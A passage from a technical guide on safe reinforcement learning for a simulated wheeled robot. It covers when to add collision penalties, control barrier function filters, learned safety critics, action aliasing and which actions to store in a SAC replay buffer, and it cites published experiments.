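During the first stage, the program should store a collision marker with every transition and calculate the penalty when it draws a batch. If collisions will set the terminal flag only in the second stage, the program should also calculate the flag when it draws a batch. Setting the flag on collisions from the start leaves the hidden penalty in place.

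The switch should happen only after the goal rate in test episodes has levelled off well above the random baseline in every seed. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* automates this by switching when the average task reward stops rising, provided it is at least 1.5 times the reward of a random policy. That minimum is too low for the wheeled robot, which would pass it with a goal rate of 3% to 15%. Requiring a goal rate of 80% is more cautious.

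Before the switch, the designer should save the networks and the buffer. A failed second stage then costs only the time since the switch.

The formula at the start of this section is a rough guide to how fast to raise the penalty. Keeping C below half of gR/p leaves a margin in which approaching the goal still has a positive expected return. The limits below assume a goal reward of 10 and a goal rate of 90%.

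| Collision rate in tests | Largest total cost per collision |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 450 |

A continuing penalty for the wheeled robot would therefore start at about 0.5 per step and reach the full 10 only once the robot crosses the obstacle in about 1% of episodes. This rule follows from the arithmetic of average returns, and nobody has tested it. The gradual transitions in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* made little difference, but its behaviour terms were much milder than a penalty of several hundred.

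A designer who prefers a learned weight can hold λ at zero until the switch, set the cost limit slightly above zero so that λ can fall, and cap λ. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest weight up to which the return stays above 75% of its value without a penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five tasks, so one task's cap is a poor guide for another. Unlike SAC agents, the agents in that study adapt to new tasks without changes to their networks, so a SAC agent needs its own sweep.

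After the switch, the goal rate and the collision rate together show whether the timing was right.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates fall towards zero, and the robot stays further from the goal | Switch too early, or penalty raised too fast | Return to the saved networks, train longer on the task and use a slower ramp |
| The goal rate dips and then recovers while collisions fall | Normal adjustment | Continue |
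| The goal rate was flat for a long time before the switch | Switch later than necessary | Switch earlier in the next run |
| The goal rate holds, but collisions hardly fall | Penalty too small, or old transitions not relabelled | Check the stored rewards, then raise the penalty |
| The rates swing up and down together | Multiplier reacting too late | Lower its learning rate or add a proportional term |

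When the right time to add the penalty is unclear, adding it late is safer than adding it early, because a late switch mostly wastes training time. In tests by Freitag and colleagues, fixed switches as late as halfway through training still gave better results than no curriculum.

### The cost of the first stage

Delaying the penalty leads to more catastrophes, since the agent has little reason to avoid them until the penalty takes effect. The number of catastrophes can also grow as the agent improves, because successful episodes are shorter and more of them fit into the same number of steps. If episodes last 100 steps on average, a first stage of 500,000 steps contains 5,000 episodes, and at a collision rate of 20% the robot drives through the obstacle in 1,000 of them.

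In a simulator these collisions are useful because, once they are relabelled, the critics can learn from them where the obstacle is as soon as the second stage begins. On hardware, a thousand collisions would probably destroy the robot, so the first stage has to run in simulation or with a safety filter, which prevents the collisions but leaves none in the buffer to relabel.

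## Keeping the agent out of catastrophic states during training

A safety filter prevents most collisions, so few penalties enter the replay buffer and the critics can fit them easily. But the designer has to supply knowledge in advance. A filter based on a control barrier function needs a model of how the robot moves and a formula for the safe region, while a learned filter needs examples of failure.

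### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) gives each state x a number that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a round obstacle, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use

h(x) = ‖p − p_o‖² − δ²,

where p is the robot's position, p_o is the obstacle's position and δ is the smallest distance the designer allows between them. The filter then limits how fast h can fall:

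dh/dt ≥ −αh(x).

Far from the obstacle, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the boundary, h is zero, so it can't fall further. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition stays in the set.

To apply the condition, the program needs a model of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. At every step it solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear limits:

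minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

If the proposed action meets the condition, the solution is that action. Otherwise, it is the nearest action that does.

Suppose a robot can control its speed, δ is 0.4 metres and α is 1 per second. The robot is 0.6 metres from the obstacle's centre and drives straight at it at 0.2 metres per second. Then h is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and it changes at a rate of −2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.24. The limit is −αh = −0.20, so the filter slows the robot to 0.167 metres per second. At 0.45 metres the filter allows only 0.047 metres per second, and at 0.4 metres the robot stops.

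The robot in the obstacle task can't slow down, and its turning rate doesn't immediately affect its distance from the obstacle, so the action doesn't appear in dh/dt. For such cases, Emam and colleagues define a second function, h₂ = dh/dt + kh, and apply the condition to h₂ instead. With k = 1 in both steps, a robot 0.8 metres from the centre and heading 30 degrees to one side of it may turn towards the obstacle at no more than 0.036 radians per second. The filter would reduce a proposed turning rate of 0.5 to this limit.

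The designer has to choose the constant k carefully. If the robot starts at 0.65 metres with the same heading, the condition requires it to turn away at 0.83 radians per second, which exceeds its limit of 0.7, even though turning away at 0.7 would keep it about 14 centimetres outside the boundary. With k = 2, the filter wouldn't restrict the turning rate there, but it would leave less room for later corrections. If the robot faces the centre exactly, the turning rate drops out of the condition, and the designer has to add a rule that picks a side. Emam and colleagues include a slack variable, which lets the program violate the condition, with a large penalty, when no action can meet it.

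These formulas assume continuous time. Yang and colleagues prove that the formulas hold approximately in simulations with short steps, typically 0.01 seconds or less. The obstacle task uses steps of 0.1 seconds, so the discrete condition h(next state) ≥ ρh(current state) fits it better. With ρ = 0.9, h can lose at most a tenth of its value per step.

### Joining the filter to SAC

The simplest way to combine a filter with SAC is to treat it as part of the environment. Emam and colleagues point out that the filter's sudden corrections then appear in the critics' training data as jumps in the robot's motion. In their version, the critics evaluate the corrected action, and the actor's gradient passes through the quadratic program. The method needs a formula for h and a rough model of the robot. During training, it learns the model's errors from data and adjusts the filter to account for them.

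Tests of the method over ten seeds on two simulated tasks produced no safety violations. Passing the gradient through the filter helped only slightly when a robot drove among round obstacles. It helped much more in a car-following task, where the filter could brake or accelerate the car abruptly. In that task, plain SAC with a filter failed to learn a useful policy in several runs.

Critics trained with the filter also assigned low values to the areas around obstacles, which Emam and colleagues attribute to the filter's corrections. Low values around an obstacle therefore don't prove that a penalty caused them. In 200 new layouts, with the filter adapted to each one, the trained policy reached the goal in only 17%, compared with 81% for SAC trained in an empty arena. A modified version that ignored the filter's correction when estimating the value of the next state reached the goal in 63%.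 This change is worth making if the obstacles will move after training.

### Learned safety critics

When the designer has no formula for the safe set, a safety critic can estimate the risk of each action. It trains much like an ordinary critic, but only on catastrophes:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 in a catastrophic state and 0 otherwise. The program rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε. The correct risk values lie between 0 and 1, so this critic doesn't have to fit the enormous range of values that a continuing penalty creates.

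As with the separate cost critics described earlier, the discount γ_risk limits how far ahead this critic can predict a collision. With a threshold of 0.2, a discount of 0.9 allows a warning up to 15 steps before an otherwise certain collision, while a discount of 0.6 allows only three. The wheeled robot needs 11 steps to turn away, so 0.6 is too low.

Three methods from 2020 differ mainly in where the critic gets its examples of failure. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, which trains the safety critic where failures are acceptable, such as in a simulator. There, SAC explores an easier version of the task, and the program favours actions just below the risk threshold because they are most informative about where the danger begins. The agent then moves to the real task, where at each step the program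 samples several actions, discards those above the threshold and picks one of the rest. If all the sampled actions are above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with plain SAC. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, the safety critic reduced drops, but plain SAC performed the task better.

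The safety guarantee of Srinivasan and colleagues assumes an accurate critic, pre-training data that cover the new task, and a safe action in every state that isn't yet catastrophic. Irrecoverable states violate the last assumption, so in practice the filter has to intervene before the robot reaches one.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do without pre-training and assume only a signal that marks each failure. Their critic deliberately overestimates risk. An extra term in its loss raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions look dangerous until the agent has evidence about them. The program samples up to 100 actions in search of one below the threshold

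ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the allowed failure rate per episode and V is the recent rate. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 3%, a recent rate of 1% gives a threshold of 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative, and the program will usually have to take the least risky action it has sampled.

Across five simulated tasks with four seeds each, this method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or better task rewards. The comparison included an agent that received a penalty of 10 for each failure. Stricter limits slowed learning, and failures still occurred when the limit was zero, because the safety critic starts out inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used on-policy updates in these tests, so the results don't show how well the filter would work with SAC.

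*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) starts from recorded violations, which don't have to include any successful attempts at the task. It uses these to train a safety critic and a separate recovery policy that minimises the estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy can therefore be trained on the task reward alone. Thananjeyan and colleagues report a trade-off between successes and violations 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and three times better on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images.

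Recent methods keep this separation. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches the actions that its safety critic accepts for the one closest to the proposed action, and uses a fallback policy only if the search fails. *FAITH* (2026) trains the task policy with PPO but trains the safety critic, a backup actor and the filter off-policy. Its replay buffer keeps old unsafe transitions so that the safety networks don't forget them.

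Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic on recent episodes because old data could make it too pessimistic. The critic's target uses the next action recorded in the episode, so reckless driving early in training would make the careful actions before it look dangerous. *FAITH* avoids this problem because the current backup actor supplies the next action.

### What an agent misses behind a filter

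*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not lower an agent's final performance. A task policy trained without knowledge of the filter can eventually do as well as one trained to satisfy the safety constraints. This result assumes that the filter stays on. Tests by Gadipudi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues showed that an agent that has always trained behind a filter may collide often once the filter is removed.

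Penalizing the agent for each blocked action can teach it about the hazard without an actual catastrophe. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both a filter and a safety reward. The robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles in the real world without the filter.

A penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep what it has learned, though. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to take over. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. An agent that was heavily penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes.

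The Pong agent whose actions the Blocker screened also kept proposing catastrophic actions, even though it received a penalty for each attempt. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues tested the agent with the randomness removed from its policy, with its learning stopped, and with both changes.

| Policy | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 |
| Deterministic | On | 0.079 |
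| Random | Off | 0.003 |
| Deterministic | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone didn't help, but stopping the learning did. They concluded that the agent forgot which actions were catastrophic once it stopped taking them, and had to take them again to relearn this. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

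This is good evidence that continued training caused the attempts, but stopping training also freezes the policy as it is at that moment, and a policy frozen at a bad moment might have kept making attempts. The agent in this test was also on-policy and had no replay buffer. SAC can keep learning from old collisions while they stay in its buffer, so it should start forgetting later. Storing collisions separately and including a few in every batch would delay forgetting further.

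### Actions that the filter makes indistinguishable

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses action aliasing, in which the filter turns different proposed actions into the same safe action. This was one of the two reasons Gadipudi and colleagues gave for collisions after they removed the filter. In the example at 0.8 metres, the filter replaces any proposed turning rate towards the obstacle above 0.036 radians per second with 0.036. The replaced rates make up 47% of the robot's possible turning rates. An accurate critic gives them all the same value, so it provides no slope to guide the actor back towards safe actions.

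With SAC, the entropy bonus may make this worse. SAC's target policy gives equal density to actions of equal value, so if the goal lies behind the obstacle, the policy will spread many of its proposed actions across the unsafe range. This follows from the formula for the target policy, though the theory of Markgraf and colleagues doesn't cover SAC.

Passing the gradient through the filter doesn't solve the problem, because a small change to a blocked proposal leaves the corrected action unchanged. In experiments with TD3, whose policy is deterministic, this approach often did worse than treating the filter as part of the environment, and some runs failed to converge. Emam and colleagues found that it did better in a car-following task with SAC. One possible reason is that SAC's stochastic policy still samples some actions that the filter doesn't change, and these provide a useful gradient.

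The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty in proportion to the squared correction:

penalty = w‖u_proposed − u_executed‖².

This restores a slope towards the safe actions, but a large weight w can reduce performance. With w = 1, a proposal to turn towards the obstacle at 0.7 radians per second incurs a penalty of about 0.44, so 23 such steps would cancel the goal reward of 10. Markgraf and colleagues found that large weights seriously reduced performance on a pendulum task. In a navigation task whose best route ran close to obstacles, the penalty slightly reduced the return of an on-policy agent.

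With suitable extra terms in the training loss, the versions that passed the gradient through the filter matched or beat the penalty method for TD3, but they took 3 to 12 times as long to train. A designer should therefore start with the filter in the environment and a small correction penalty.

### Filters that block too much or too little

An over-cautious filter can cause the same exploration failure as an excessive penalty. If a safety critic wrongly rejects every action that leads into a narrow passage, the agent never enters it and collects no data there that could correct the mistake. In a cart-pole balancing experiment, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed a term that discouraged unnecessary corrections. The filter still kept the system safe, but the agent performed the task worse.

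The risk threshold directly affects the agent's route. In Srinivasan and colleagues' bridge task, with noise added to the actions, a threshold of 0.05 made the agent go all the way around the lava, while 0.2 let it cross between the pits. The agent still reached the goal by the longer route, but if the bridge had been the only route, the stricter threshold might have kept it from reaching the goal.

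In a simulator, the designer can measure how often the filter blocks a harmless action. The program restarts from a sample of states where the filter blocked an action, carries out that action, and then takes the best available evasive action. If the robot usually escapes without a collision, the filter is too strict. Comparing how often the robot reaches the goal at two or three filter thresholds will show whether this strictness affects the task.

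A filter can also miss catastrophes, and an agent can learn to exploit those gaps. Saunders and colleagues counted losing a life on the first level of Road Runner as a catastrophe, but agents could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where an early version of the Blocker did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no filter. Correcting mistakes in the training labels took 20 minutes and reduced deaths by a factor of 20, but some still occurred.

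Human supervision also becomes expensive when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The designer should therefore collect the examples early, while the agent still makes many mistakes.

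### Which action to store in the buffer

When the filter replaces an action, the program can store either the proposed action or the executed one with the resulting reward and next state. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy on the proposed action. They argue that a policy trained on the executed action can't connect its proposal with what followed and may keep proposing the same unsafe action. Emam and colleagues store the executed action, as do Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

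Suppose the robot proposes a sharp turn into the obstacle, the filter steers it past, and the return from there is 6. Storing the proposed action trains the critics to value that turn at 6. That value is correct while the same filter is on but badly wrong without it. It also becomes outdated if the filter changes during training, as a learned or decaying filter does. On-policy training soon discards such data, but SAC may sample it for another million steps.

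Storing the executed action keeps the transition accurate even if the filter is later changed or removed. But the critics then have no data on the unsafe turn, so they have to extrapolate its value. If they overestimate it, the actor will propose the turn, the filter will replace it, and nothing in the buffer will correct the error. The error can also enter SAC's targets, because they sample the next action from the actor. To prevent this, the program should pass that sampled action through the filter before the critics evaluate it, and do the same in the actor's update.

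The safest choice is to store both the proposed action and the executed one, and to record whether the filter changed the action. The safety critic should always train on the executed action, since that is the one that did or didn't cause a collision. The task critics can train on either.

| Situation | Action for the task critics |
|---|---|
| Fixed filter that stays on, and is slow or hard to run inside the update | Proposed |
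| Filter that changes during training | Executed, with the current filter applied to sampled actions |
| Filter that the designer will remove | Executed, plus collision data or a correction penalty |
| Filter that rejects an action and samples another from the policy | Executed |

### Choosing a method

No study described here compares all of these filters on the same task with SAC, so the guide below is based mainly on the information each method requires and how it fails.

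| Knowledge of the dynamics | Where the agent trains | Filter at deployment | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model and a formula for the safe set | Simulator or hardware | On | Control barrier function, with the same filter in training and deployment |
| Good model and a formula for the safe set | Simulator | Off | Start with the filter and withdraw it gradually, as Guerrier and colleagues did, or add a small correction penalty; test with the filter off |
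| No usable model | Simulator first, then hardware | On | Pre-train a safety critic in the simulator, where collisions do no damage |
| No usable model | Hardware, with recorded failures | On | Safety critic and recovery policy trained on the recordings |
| No usable model | Hardware, with no recorded failures | On | Conservative safety critic if some failures are acceptable; otherwise human supervision |
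| Any | Simulator only | Off | Train without a filter if a delayed or smaller penalty works, since the collisions provide useful data |
| Any | Hardware only | Off | Keep the filter on until tests in a protected setting show that the agent is safe without it |
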